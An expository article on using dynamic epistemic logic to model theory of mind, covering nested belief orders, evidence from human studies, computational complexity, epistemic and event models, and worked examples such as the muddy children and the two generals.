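# Modelling theory of mind with dynamic epistemic logic, and the computational complexity of checking the models

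## Theory of mind as a reasoning problem

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions, to oneself and others and to reason about them. Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic for representing what several agents know or believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, and for computing how this changes when, for example, someone makes an announcement or moves an object while another agent is out of the room. Logicians and cognitive scientists have used it to model theory of mind because it lets them work out exactly who believes what and measure how much computation this takes. In the worst case, the amount is enormous. The main dispute is about what causes this, and in particular whether the cause is the nesting of beliefs inside beliefs.

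The order of an attribution is its depth of nesting. The logician Rineke Verbrugge (2023) gives an example in *Reasoning about Reasoning about Reasoning*. "Ann has published a novel under a pseudonym" is of order zero, because it states a fact about the world and involves nobody's view of it. "Bob knows that Ann wrote the novel" is first-order, and "Ann does not know that Bob knows" is second-order. Further nesting is grammatical, as in a sentence about Bob's suspicions about Ann's ignorance.

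Researchers count orders of theory of mind differently. Many studies of adults add one for the person doing the thinking, so "I think that you believe it" is second-order. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, count how often a thinker switches perspective. If Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about a surprise party, the sentence has three attributions, but Amy switches perspective only twice, so they call her reasoning second-order. Below, order means the number of nested attributions in the sentence, not counting the reader who judges it.

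The best-known test of first-order reasoning is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move and now has a false belief about where the marble is. Five-year-olds and some four-year-olds typically get this right, while three-year-olds point to the box, as Smith-Flores (2021) notes in *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions*. Infants have succeeded at 15 months in versions that measure how long they look instead of asking for a prediction. Children pass second-order tests later, at around six or seven, according to *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*.

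### The suspicion that it is too hard

People attribute beliefs to others all day with little visible effort, yet many cognitive scientists and philosophers have argued that this should be too hard for them. The psychologist Ian Apperly thought researchers should be "extremely worried by the potentially intractable computational problems posed by mindreading" (another term for theory of mind), because a person may have any number of beliefs, and any of them might affect what she thinks or does next. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) quote him in the introduction to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, the central complexity study in this field. "Intractable" means, roughly, that the computation outgrows any realistic resources as situations get bigger. Few of the people who call theory of mind intractable define the term more precisely.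 Van de Pol (2015) complained in her earlier thesis, *How Difficult is it to Think that you Think that I Think*, that it is often unclear what they mean, or whether they all mean the same thing.

Apperly's worry is about relevance, but the more common guess is that nesting makes the reasoning hard, and simple arithmetic makes this plausible. In *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) imagine a spectator at a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places. At first order there are four possibilities, since either player may have either place in mind. Each further order doubles the number, so there are 64 at fifth order. With A agents, L locations and R levels, the count is AL × (AL − L)^(R−1). Three characters and two possible beliefs give 393,216 possibilities at ninth order. Growth is similar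 in another formalism, used in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, where simulated buyers and sellers try to outwit each other. An agent reasoning at level k has to solve |M|^k separate planning problems, where |M| is the number of types of opponent it considers possible.

These counts explain the guess but don't prove it, because a large number of possibilities makes a problem hard only if no method can avoid searching through them. Twenty names can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 different sequences, yet a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than a hundred comparisons, without checking most of those sequences.

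### The order at which people fail

If nesting makes this reasoning hard, people should do worse as the order rises, and several studies report that they do. These studies used short stories about a few characters, followed by questions about what one character thinks another wants a third to believe. In *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, Dunbar (2008) summarised his group's work with Kinderman and with Stiller and put the adult limit at fifth order, with about two-thirds of people reaching their limit there or earlier. He counts the thinker's own state, so his fifth order is fourth order in this report. The same difference in counting probably explains why some later authors place the drop in performance "from" the fourth level and others "after" it. Mentalising skill also seems to matter outside the laboratory. In *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social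 network size*, Stiller and Dunbar (2007) found that it helped to explain how many friends people had in their innermost circle.

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) doubted the test. Of the 50 mental-state questions in the standard set, they found 13 that readers could break into separate, shallower claims and 7 that readers could not answer from the story. They wrote four new stories, filmed them in both acted and narrated versions, and asked 66 Edinburgh students to choose between two continuations at each level from one to seven. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy showed no significant decline with level, though their confidence fell.

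Wilson and colleagues then criticised these results on the same grounds. They argued that more than half of the questions used by O'Grady's group and a similar study were either unclearly worded or had the same answer whether a reader followed all of the chain or only part of it. In their own stories, the characters' views differ more. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house and garden, and participants must say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. With seven answers to choose from and the story still on the screen, participants got 17% of these fifth-order questions right, hardly better than chance (14%), compared with 80% on the older kind of story. In a second study, accuracy rose from 15% to 45% when participants received a large bonus, encouragement to take their time, and easier questions leading up to the hard one.

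The question is still open. Jones, Trott and Bergen replicated the seven-level result with O'Grady's method and with a stricter measure. The largest recent data set shows no steady decline either. It consists of 29,259 responses that Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) collected for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. From first to fifth order, in the count used here, the majority of respondents was right on 96, 93, 82, 98 and 82% of the items. But these were true-or-false items, the format most open to lucky guesses, and a majority can be right on an item that many individuals get wrong.

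So the point at which people fail depends heavily on the test. These drops are also hard to attribute to order, because a fair fifth-order question needs a story with at least five points of view and enough events to make them differ. Higher-order questions therefore tend to come with more characters and more to keep track of. Wilson and colleagues found that adults made mistakes even on the second-order questions about the new stories, although many five- and six-year-olds pass ordinary second-order tests. They attributed the mistakes to the number of characters, locations and steps in the plot. If that is right, the same order of reasoning can be easy in one story and difficult in another. Separating the two influences requires a statement of the problem in which order can vary independently of everything else.

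### Stating the capacity as a problem

The usual starting point is a distinction by David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, between three levels of describing an information-processing system. The computational level describes only what the system computes, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level adds the procedure and the way the system encodes its information, and the implementational level adds the physical machinery. Many algorithms can compute the same mapping, and each can run on many kinds of machine. Addition, for example, maps two numbers to their sum. Long addition on paper and binary addition in a chip are different algorithms for this mapping, and gears or transistors can carry out either.

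Van de Pol and colleagues work at the computational level because if a mapping is intractable, every algorithm for it is too slow on some inputs, including whichever one the brain uses. The argument also requires that limits proved for computers apply to brains. Complexity theorists generally accept that reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, and van de Pol extends this to cognition by treating it as computation in a broad sense.

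Complexity theory deals most easily with yes-or-no problems, and theory of mind fits that form. The input is a description of a situation, a sequence of events, and a statement about what somebody believes. The answer is "yes" if the statement is true after the events and "no" otherwise. For Sally and Anne, the situation is that the marble is in the basket and both girls know it. The events are that Sally leaves and Anne moves the marble. The statement is "Sally believes the marble is in the basket", and the answer is yes. A "where" question becomes a short series of yes-or-no questions, one for each hiding place.

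The definition covers situations and statements of every size and sets no limit on order, whereas earlier models had mostly fitted one particular task. Its drawback is that whoever writes down the input has already decided which facts and beliefs matter, so it largely leaves out Apperly's worry about relevance, though it keeps the nesting.

### What "hard" means

An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes on the worst input of size n. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat these problems as tractable. Exponential running times, such as 2^n, grow much faster as n increases. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2^n is 1,024. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30. Van de Pol gives 10^18 steps per second as a generous upper limit for a human brain. At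 that speed, a million steps take a trillionth of a second and 2^100 steps take about 40,000 years.

NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" is easy to check given the right evidence. One example is whether a set of cities has a round trip shorter than some limit. Finding such a route may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up its distances. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the algorithm can reuse its memory, it can work through exponentially many cases one after another. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. There must be a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, so there is no obvious short piece of evidence that would prove a "yes".

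Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes are different; in 2018, van de Pol and colleagues described the separation of P from NP as commonly believed but unproven. To argue that a particular problem is intractable, researchers therefore compare it with other problems.

A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE. Logicians had some reason to expect this level of difficulty in theory of mind problems. Verbrugge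 points out that in the standard logics of knowledge and belief for several agents, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a formula is true in at least one situation. Checking a statement against a given situation and its events is a separate problem and needs its own proof.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst inputs as input size grows. Small inputs may still be easy, and so may large ones with a helpful structure. For example, the round-trip problem is hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the best route follows the circle. A proof that theory of mind is PSPACE-hard therefore leaves open which feature of a situation makes the problem hard and whether everyday situations have that feature. The second question matters for anyone who holds that human cognition must be tractable.

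### Where the logic came from

The logic behind these proofs is older than the interest in its complexity. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds: Bob knows that Ann wrote the novel if she wrote it in every world compatible with what he knows. The same analysis covers nested knowledge, because each of those worlds also settles what Ann considers possible. But Hintikka's models did not describe how knowledge changes. In 1989 Jan Plaza added public announcements, after which everyone discards the worlds where the announced statement was false, and Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld developed a similar idea independently in the 1990s. Public announcements reach everybody, so they cannot represent an event that Sally misses. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki modelled events as Hintikka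 had modelled situations, with several events that might be taking place and, for each agent, a record of which ones she considers possible. Anne can then move the marble while Sally believes that nothing is happening. Later authors let events change facts as well as beliefs, as the move from basket to box requires.

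## Describing who knows and believes what

An epistemic model represents a situation, such as two girls looking at a marble in a basket. It consists of a set of possible worlds, a list of the basic facts that are true in each world, and one relation per agent. The relation R_a for agent a contains the pair of worlds (w, v) if agent a, in world w, considers v possible. The modeller also marks one world, called the designated world, as the actual one. Events, such as someone moving the marble, have their own models, called event models.

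### A coin that only one person has seen

De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, tell a story that needs only two worlds. Ayla flips a coin, sees how it lands and hides it from Blair, who knows that Ayla has seen it. Say it landed heads. Let h stand for "the coin shows heads". It is true in world w1, the designated world, and false in world w2. With a for Ayla and b for Blair, the relations are:

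R_a = {(w1, w1), (w2, w2)}

R_b = {(w1, w1), (w1, w2), (w2, w1), (w2, w2)}

Ayla has seen the coin in both worlds, so in each world she considers only that world possible. Blair can't tell the two worlds apart, so in each she considers both possible. Ayla knows that w2 is not the actual world, but the model has to include it because Blair doesn't know this.

The language for describing such models uses letters, like h, for basic facts and combines them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"). It also has two operators for each agent a. K_a φ means that a knows φ, and B_a φ means that a believes φ. The operators can be nested, because φ can be any formula, including one that already contains K or B.

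A formula is true or false at a world w. A letter is true at w if the model lists it as true there, and "not", "and" and "or" work as usual. K_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world that a considers possible from w. B_a φ follows the same rule, but a model for both operators needs two relations for each agent, one for knowledge and one for belief.

The formula ¬K_b h means "Blair does not know heads". Its truth at w1 depends on the worlds Blair considers possible there, which are w1 and w2. Since h is false at w2, K_b h is false at w1, so ¬K_b h is true at w1.

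"Blair knows that Ayla knows which side is up" is K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h). Again, the part after K_b has to hold at both w1 and w2. At w1, Ayla considers only w1 possible and h is true there, so K_a h holds. At w2, she considers only w2 possible and h is false there, so K_a ¬h holds. The "or" is therefore true at both worlds, so the whole formula is true at w1. "Blair knows that Ayla knows it is heads", K_b K_a h, is false because K_a h fails at w2.

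The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of K or B operators nested inside one another. Van de Pol and colleagues use it as the formal counterpart of order. Formulas of the same length can differ in modal depth. Two formulas from van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues' *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), K_a(q ∧ K_b p) and K_a q ∧ K_b p, contain the same five symbols, not counting brackets, but the first has depth two and the second depth one.

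### Knowledge or belief

Without conditions on the relations, an agent can "know" something false. Modellers usually adopt the S5 conditions for knowledge, which rule this out, and the KD45 conditions for belief, which allow false beliefs.

| Condition on an agent's relation | What it guarantees | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: every world is possible from itself | What the agent knows is true | yes | no |
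| Serial: from every world, at least one world is possible | The agent never believes a contradiction | yes | yes |
| Transitive: if v is possible from w, and u from v, then u is possible from w | If she knows something, she knows that she knows it | yes | yes |
| Euclidean: if v and u are both possible from w, then u is possible from v | If she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't | yes | yes |

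The S5 conditions make the relation an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. S5 is most plausible when knowledge comes from observation. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a processor that can read the variables x and y but not z. Two states are indistinguishable to it exactly when they have the same values of x and y. Any relation defined this way meets the S5 conditions, and the coin model meets them too.

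S5 is harder to defend as a description of knowledge in general. The last row of the table, negative introspection, draws the most objections. Someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox, a puzzle about sentences like "it's raining but I don't believe it", doesn't know what it is and probably doesn't know that she doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) also records objections to the row above negative introspection, such as Timothy Williamson's argument that people whose observations are slightly inexact can know something without knowing that they know it. KD45 keeps both rows, so it is no more realistic on this point.

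KD45 is a better choice than S5 for false-belief tasks, because an S5 agent always considers the actual world possible and so cannot hold a false belief. In KD45, Blair can wrongly believe that the coin shows tails. Her relation is then {(w1, w2), (w2, w2)}, which means that in w1, the actual world, she considers only w2 possible. B_b ¬h is therefore true at w1, although h is true there as well. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) modelled a version of the Sally-Anne story with S5 relations, and Sally ended up not knowing where the marble was, rather than believing that it was still in the basket.

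When a model has operators for both knowledge and belief, four principles that look harmless individually can together turn belief into knowledge: negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief, "whoever knows φ believes it", and "whoever believes φ believes that she knows it". Suppose an agent believes φ but doesn't know it. By the last principle, she believes that she knows φ. By negative introspection, she knows that she doesn't know φ, so she also believes that she doesn't. These two beliefs contradict each other, which consistency forbids. Anyone who believes φ must therefore know it, so false belief is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving up any one of the four principles avoids this result.

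### Whose view the model takes

A single-pointed model has one designated world and describes the situation as an all-knowing outsider would see it. This suits a story whose narrator tells everything, but it suits an agent inside the situation less well, since she may not know which world is actual. A multi-pointed model can represent her view by designating several worlds, and a formula is true in the model if it is true at all of them.

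Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, explains the difference between an outsider's model and an agent's own with a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present and doesn't know which of two post offices has it. The present is at the second. The outsider's model designates only the world where it is there, so "the present is at the second post office" is true in that model. The father's own model designates both worlds, so neither this sentence nor its negation is true in it, but "the present is at one of the two" is.

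Several designated worlds can also represent uncertainty that an agent expects to resolve. When the father plans a trip to the first post office, he doesn't know whether he will come home with the present, so both outcomes are designated. But his relation doesn't connect them, because he will know which one is true once he has been there.

Bolander and Andersen point out that in an S5 model built from an agent's own point of view, φ is true exactly when "the agent knows φ" is true. Adding the thinker to the formula as one more agent therefore raises its depth by one without changing whether it is true. Many studies of adults count an extra order for the person doing the thinking. In these models, the disagreement over whether to count it is only a difference in counting convention.

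The modeller also decides which facts and agents to include. Each additional fact can double the number of worlds, so it helps to leave out whatever the question doesn't depend on. However, standard models can't represent a fact that nobody has thought of yet. An agent may be unsure whether there is a dog in the yard, but the model can't describe her as never having considered the possibility.

### What everyone knows, and common knowledge

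"Everyone knows φ" means that Ayla knows φ, Blair knows φ, and so on through the group. φ is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a model, this means that φ is true at every world reachable from the designated one in any number of steps, where each step can follow any agent's relation.

Three worlds are enough to show that something everyone knows may not be common knowledge. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayla and Blair both know that a coin shows heads, but Blair doesn't know that Ayla knows. The coin shows heads in u1 and u2 and tails in u3, and u1 is the actual world. Blair can't tell u1 from u2, and Ayla can't tell u2 from u3. Heads is not common knowledge at u1, because a step along Blair's relation leads to u2, and a step along Ayla's then leads to u3, where the coin shows tails.

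No formula built only from the K operators can express common knowledge. The truth of a formula of depth n depends only on worlds within n steps of the designated one, so a tails world n + 1 steps away can't affect it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the difference between finite levels of knowledge and common knowledge with two people arranging dinner by email. Ann writes to Bob, but doesn't know whether he has read the message. Bob replies, but doesn't know whether she has read the reply. Each email adds one level of knowledge and leaves its sender unsure about the next.

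Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that practical systems of communicating computers cannot attain common knowledge, and proposed weaker versions that they often can attain. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers a revised definition for settings where the traditional kind does not arise. In an epistemic model, however, a modeller can easily create common knowledge, even by accident, because anything true at every world in the model is common knowledge among its agents. In the two-world coin model, it is common knowledge that Ayla knows which side is up, because she knows it in both worlds.

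### Checking a formula by labelling

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula is true in a given model. For a fixed model there is a simple method. List all the subformulas, the smaller formulas from which the given one is built, with each one placed after its own parts. Then go down the list and label every world "true" or "false" for each subformula, using the labels already there. For K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) in the coin model, the result is:

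| Subformula | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| h | true | false |
| ¬h | false | true |
| K_a h | true | false |
| K_a ¬h | false | true |
| K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h | true | true |
| K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) | true | true |

Filling in a row for K_b requires checking each pair in Blair's relation once. No row takes more steps than the size of the model, which is the number of worlds plus the number of pairs in all the relations. The total is therefore at most the length of the formula times the size of the model, which is a polynomial bound. The coin model has two worlds and six pairs, so the six rows take at most 6 × 8 = 48 steps.

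Each extra level of nesting adds one row, so in a fixed model it takes little extra computation, however deep the nesting. Nesting seemed to need much more because the number of chains of the form "Blair thinks it possible that Ayla thinks it possible that..." can double with every level. But the chains keep passing through the same worlds, and the labels make it unnecessary to follow each chain separately.

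Van Ditmarsch and colleagues warn that although checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model, the model itself may be enormous. Even with a single agent, n basic facts may require 2^n worlds, so twenty facts may require about a million.

### How mistakes show up

The labelling method doesn't test whether the model fits the story. The modeller can check this by evaluating sentences whose truth value is obvious from the story. If the modeller forgets w2, for example, the only world left is one where the coin shows heads, so K_b h comes out true even though Blair shouldn't know that the coin shows heads.

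Higher-order mistakes are easier to overlook. Suppose Blair isn't sure whether Ayla looked at the coin. The two-world model is still correct about the coin itself, but it wrongly makes "Blair knows that Ayla knows which side is up" true. Fixing this takes two more worlds, one with heads and one with tails, which Ayla can't tell apart because in them she hasn't looked. Blair considers all four worlds possible. The two heads worlds have the same basic facts and differ only in what Ayla knows.

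Removing such duplicates can change what agents know. In the three-world example, removing u1 and making u2 the actual world leaves the coin showing heads, but Ayla no longer knows it. The serial condition requires an agent's relation to have at least one pair starting from every world. Without a pair from some world, she would consider no worlds possible there, so every formula would be vacuously true at all of them, and she would believe every formula, including contradictions.

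This sort of mistake appears in published work, including De Haan and van de Pol's caption for the coin toss. The caption assigns agent a the relation under which heads and tails are indistinguishable, but in their story agent a is Ayla, who saw the coin. Checking whether Ayla knows the result reveals the mistake, which doesn't affect their theorems.

### Agents who miss nothing

Agents in these models believe every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they believe. This unrealistic feature is called logical omniscience. If φ is true at all the worlds an agent considers possible, and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true at all those worlds, so she believes it. Logical omniscience comes from the truth rule for K and B, so no condition on the relations removes it, including those of S5 and KD45.

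Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of an agent who knows today's date, the day of the week and the rules of the calendar, and who therefore knows which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. By the same reasoning, she knows the prime factors of any large number, although cryptography depends on real people and computers being unable to find them in reasonable time. This idealisation may do no harm when the agent is a processor reading two variables, but it is a more serious problem when the agents are supposed to be people.

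## Updating the description after announcements and observations

Dynamic epistemic logic computes a new epistemic model from the old one and a description of an event, so a modeller doesn't have to draw up the new model by hand. The simplest event is a public announcement. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone hears it, and so on. The update deletes every world where the announced statement is false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

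In the coin model, Ayla knows that the coin shows heads and Blair doesn't. If someone announces "heads", the announcement removes w2, leaving only w1. Blair then considers only w1 possible, so she knows h. Since h is true in every remaining world, it is also common knowledge.

In public announcement logic, the formula [φ!]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". If φ is true at a world w, then [φ!]ψ is true at w when ψ is true at w in the smaller model left after deleting all the worlds where φ is false. If φ is false at w, nobody can truthfully announce it there, and [φ!]ψ counts as true by default. The logic therefore assumes that announcements are true and that everyone accepts them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes as often unrealistic.

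The deletion rule also does not depend on who is speaking, so the modeller has to include the speaker's knowledge in the announcement. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ann and Bob each hold a card that is red or white, and each sees only their own, so there are four worlds. Ann says, "We do not both have white cards." Announcing this sentence alone deletes only the world with two white cards. But Ann can't see Bob's card, so she can know that her sentence is true only if her own card is red. The announcement should therefore be "Ann knows that they do not both have white cards", which deletes both worlds where her card is white, so Bob learns that her card is red.

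Even a statement about ignorance can reveal facts. In one of Verbrugge's examples, Ann, Bob and Carol each hold one of three cards (white, blue and red), so there are six possible worlds. The announcement "Ann considers it possible that Bob has the red card" deletes the two worlds where Ann has the red card. If someone then announces that Bob doesn't have it either, two worlds remain, and Carol has the red card in both.

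### The muddy children

Three children all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks the children to step forward if they know whether their own forehead is muddy. Nobody moves the first two times he asks, but all three step forward the third time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* solves a version with two muddy children by treating the children's silence as a public announcement that no child knows whether their own forehead is muddy. The same method works for three. With d for dirty and c for clean, ddc is the world where only the third child is clean, and ddd is the actual world, where all three are dirty.

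| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | none | 8 |
| "At least one of you has mud on your forehead" | ccc | 7 |
| First silence | dcc, cdc, ccd | 4 |
| Second silence | ddc, dcd, cdd | 1 |

In dcc, where only the first child is muddy, she sees two clean foreheads and initially considers dcc and ccc possible. Once the father has ruled out ccc, she knows she is muddy and would step forward at the first request. Nobody does, which rules out dcc and, by the same reasoning, cdc and ccd. In ddc, the first child can't tell ddc from cdc until nobody steps forward at the first request, which rules out cdc. She would then step forward at the second request. Nobody does, which rules out ddc and, by the same reasoning, dcd and cdd, so only ddd remains. In general, if m children are muddy, they step forward at the m-th request.

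The father's statement matters even though each child can already see two muddy foreheads. Without it, the children's silences would delete no worlds, because no child knows their own state in any of the eight original worlds. The statement changes what the children know at modal depth three. Before he speaks, the first child considers cdd possible. In cdd, the second child considers ccd possible, and in ccd, the third child considers ccc possible. So the first child does not know that the second knows that the third knows that somebody is muddy. Once ccc is deleted, the first child does know this, and it is common knowledge that somebody is muddy.

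### Announcements that make themselves false

The second silence amounts to an announcement that no child knows their own state. The announcement is true when it is made but becomes false immediately, because every child learns their own state from it.

Sentences of the form "p, and you do not know it" always become false once they are truthfully announced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "You don't know that I play cello", which in conversation implies that the speaker does play. As a formula it is p ∧ ¬K_a p, where a is the hearer. If the hearer can't tell a p-world from a ¬p-world, the formula is true in the p-world and false in the other, so the announcement deletes the ¬p-world. The hearer now knows p, which makes the formula false, so the speaker can't truthfully repeat it.

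People therefore don't always know φ after someone has announced φ. Logicians call a formula successful if it is always true after its own announcement, and a successful formula does become common knowledge when someone announces it. Basic facts are successful, and so is every formula that combines basic facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and K. These formulas stay true because K_a φ requires φ to be true at all the worlds that a considers possible, and an announcement only removes worlds. The formula ¬K_a p can become false because it requires a world that a considers possible where p is false, and the announcement may remove that world.

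### Event models and the product update

Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's logic also covered announcements to a group cut off from everyone else. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The logic of public announcements, common knowledge, and private suspicions*, went further with event models, which can also represent a glance or a message that may have got lost. In the version that includes changes of fact, an event model has four parts:

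- a finite set of events that may be happening, at least one of them designated as actual
- a relation S_a for each agent a, containing the pair (e, f) if a thinks f may be happening when e happens
- a precondition pre(e) for each event e, which is a formula that must be true for e to occur
- a postcondition post(e) for each event e, which lists the basic facts that e makes true or false

The product update combines an epistemic model with an event model. It has one clause for each part of the new epistemic model:

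1. **Worlds.** The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w. The pair (w, e) stands for the situation after e has happened in w.
2. **Relations.** Agent a considers (v, f) possible from (w, e) if she considered v possible from w and thinks f may be happening when e happens. Both conditions must hold.
3. **Facts.** A basic fact p is true at (w, e) if post(e) makes it true, or if it was true at w and post(e) doesn't make it false.
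4. **Designated worlds.** (w, e) is designated if w and e both are.

The relations clause gives agents perfect memory. If Ayla could tell w from v before the event, she can tell any world that comes from w apart from any world that comes from v. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) also requires at least one designated world-event pair in which the world satisfies the event's precondition. Otherwise the update is undefined, because the event couldn't have happened.

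It is also possible to answer questions about the new situation without building the new model. Write [E, e]φ for "φ is true after event e of the event model E". Then:

[E, e]K_a φ is equivalent to pre(e) → (K_a [E, f]φ for every f with (e, f) in S_a)

If event e can occur, agent a will know φ afterwards exactly when she already knows, for every event she thinks may be happening, that φ will be true if that event occurs. Similar rules cover "not", "and" and the basic facts. Applying these rules repeatedly removes every event operator and leaves an ordinary formula to check in the original model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't work once the language includes common knowledge.

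### How much the others notice

Suppose neither Ayla nor Blair has seen the coin. There are two worlds, w1 with heads and w2 with tails, and neither agent can tell them apart. The coin actually shows heads. Ayla then learns this in one of four ways, which differ in what Blair notices. In each event model below, e is the designated event, and an agent's arrow from e to f means that when e happens, the agent thinks f may be happening.

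| How Ayla learns it | Events and preconditions | Ayla's arrows | Blair's arrows | Worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | e: h | e→e | e→e | 1 |
| Semi-private announcement | e: h; f: ¬h | e→e, f→f | e→e, e→f, f→e, f→f | 2 |
| Blair suspects that Ayla looked | e: h; f: ¬h; g: none | e→e, f→f, g→g | all nine | 4 |
| Fully private announcement | e: h; g: none | e→e, g→g | e→g, g→g | 3 |

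In a semi-private announcement, some agents learn which of two statements is true, and the others learn only that those agents have learned it. Here, Blair sees Ayla look at the coin but doesn't see the coin. Only two of the four world-event pairs, (w1, e) and (w2, f), have a world that satisfies the event's precondition. Ayla can tell these pairs apart but Blair can't, so the result is the two-world coin model.

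If Blair merely suspects that Ayla looked, the event model also needs g, the event in which Ayla doesn't look. Since g has no precondition, it can happen in both worlds. The update gives the four-world model that the previous section used for Blair's uncertainty about Ayla. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same kind of event model for Ann, who may have peeked at Bob's card while he was out of the room. It considers the objection that Bob already knows his card is red, so he has no reason to think that Ann may have seen a white one. The event model describes only what the agents know about the event. Their knowledge of the cards is in the epistemic model, and the product update combines the two. The same event model therefore also works when Bob doesn't know the colour of his card.

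A fully private announcement leaves Blair with no suspicion. Her only arrow from e leads to g, the event in which nothing happens. In the actual world, (w1, e), Ayla believes the coin is heads, while Blair considers only (w1, g) and (w2, g) possible and believes that Ayla is still ignorant. Because this last belief is false, the updated model no longer meets the S5 conditions that the original met. Events that an agent misses produce false beliefs in the same way, and so do lies, though their preconditions and arrows are different.

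If Blair later hears the true announcement "Ayla believes that it's heads", the update deletes both of the worlds she considers possible, because Ayla doesn't believe heads in either. Blair is left with no possible worlds, so she believes every formula. Announcing "heads" instead would avoid this problem, because it would leave her with (w1, g).

The basic product update thus gives an agent no way to change her mind. One solution is to allow only announcements that every agent already considers possible. Another is to rank the worlds by plausibility, so that an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. Surprising news can then reorder the worlds without deleting any. *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs* (2024) instead constructs event models for private messages that bring about a chosen belief while keeping the agents' beliefs consistent where possible.

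### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Bolander and Lequen use the product update to work through the coordinated attack problem. Generals i and j are camped at different sites near a fortified place. They can take it only by attacking together, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They communicate by messenger, but the enemy may catch him.

Let d stand for "i attacks at dawn", m_i for "the messenger is at i's camp" and m_j for "the messenger is at j's camp". The initial model has two worlds. Both d and m_i are true in the actual world, while only m_i is true in the other. General i can tell the two worlds apart, but general j can't.

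The event model for the message from i to j has two events, of which "delivery" is the actual one:

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | d and m_i | m_i becomes false, m_j becomes true |
| Capture | none | m_i and m_j are both false |

General j can tell delivery from capture by whether the messenger arrives, but general i can't. The precondition for delivery includes the content of the message, d. Since delivery can occur only if d is true, j learns d from it.

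Delivery is possible only in the actual world and capture is possible in both, so the first update produces three worlds. General i can't distinguish delivery from capture in a world where d is true. General j, if no messenger comes, can't distinguish capture when d is true from capture when d is false. The worlds therefore form a chain. For the reply, i and j swap roles. It can arrive only if the messenger is at j's camp, which is true in just one of the three worlds, so the second update adds one world. The chains look like this, with the actual world on the left and each link labelled with the general who can't tell its two ends apart:

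```
Start:             d –j– ¬d
After 1 message:   d –i– d –j– ¬d
After 2 messages:  d –j– d –i– d –j– ¬d
After 3 messages:  d –i– d –j– d –i– d –j– ¬d
```

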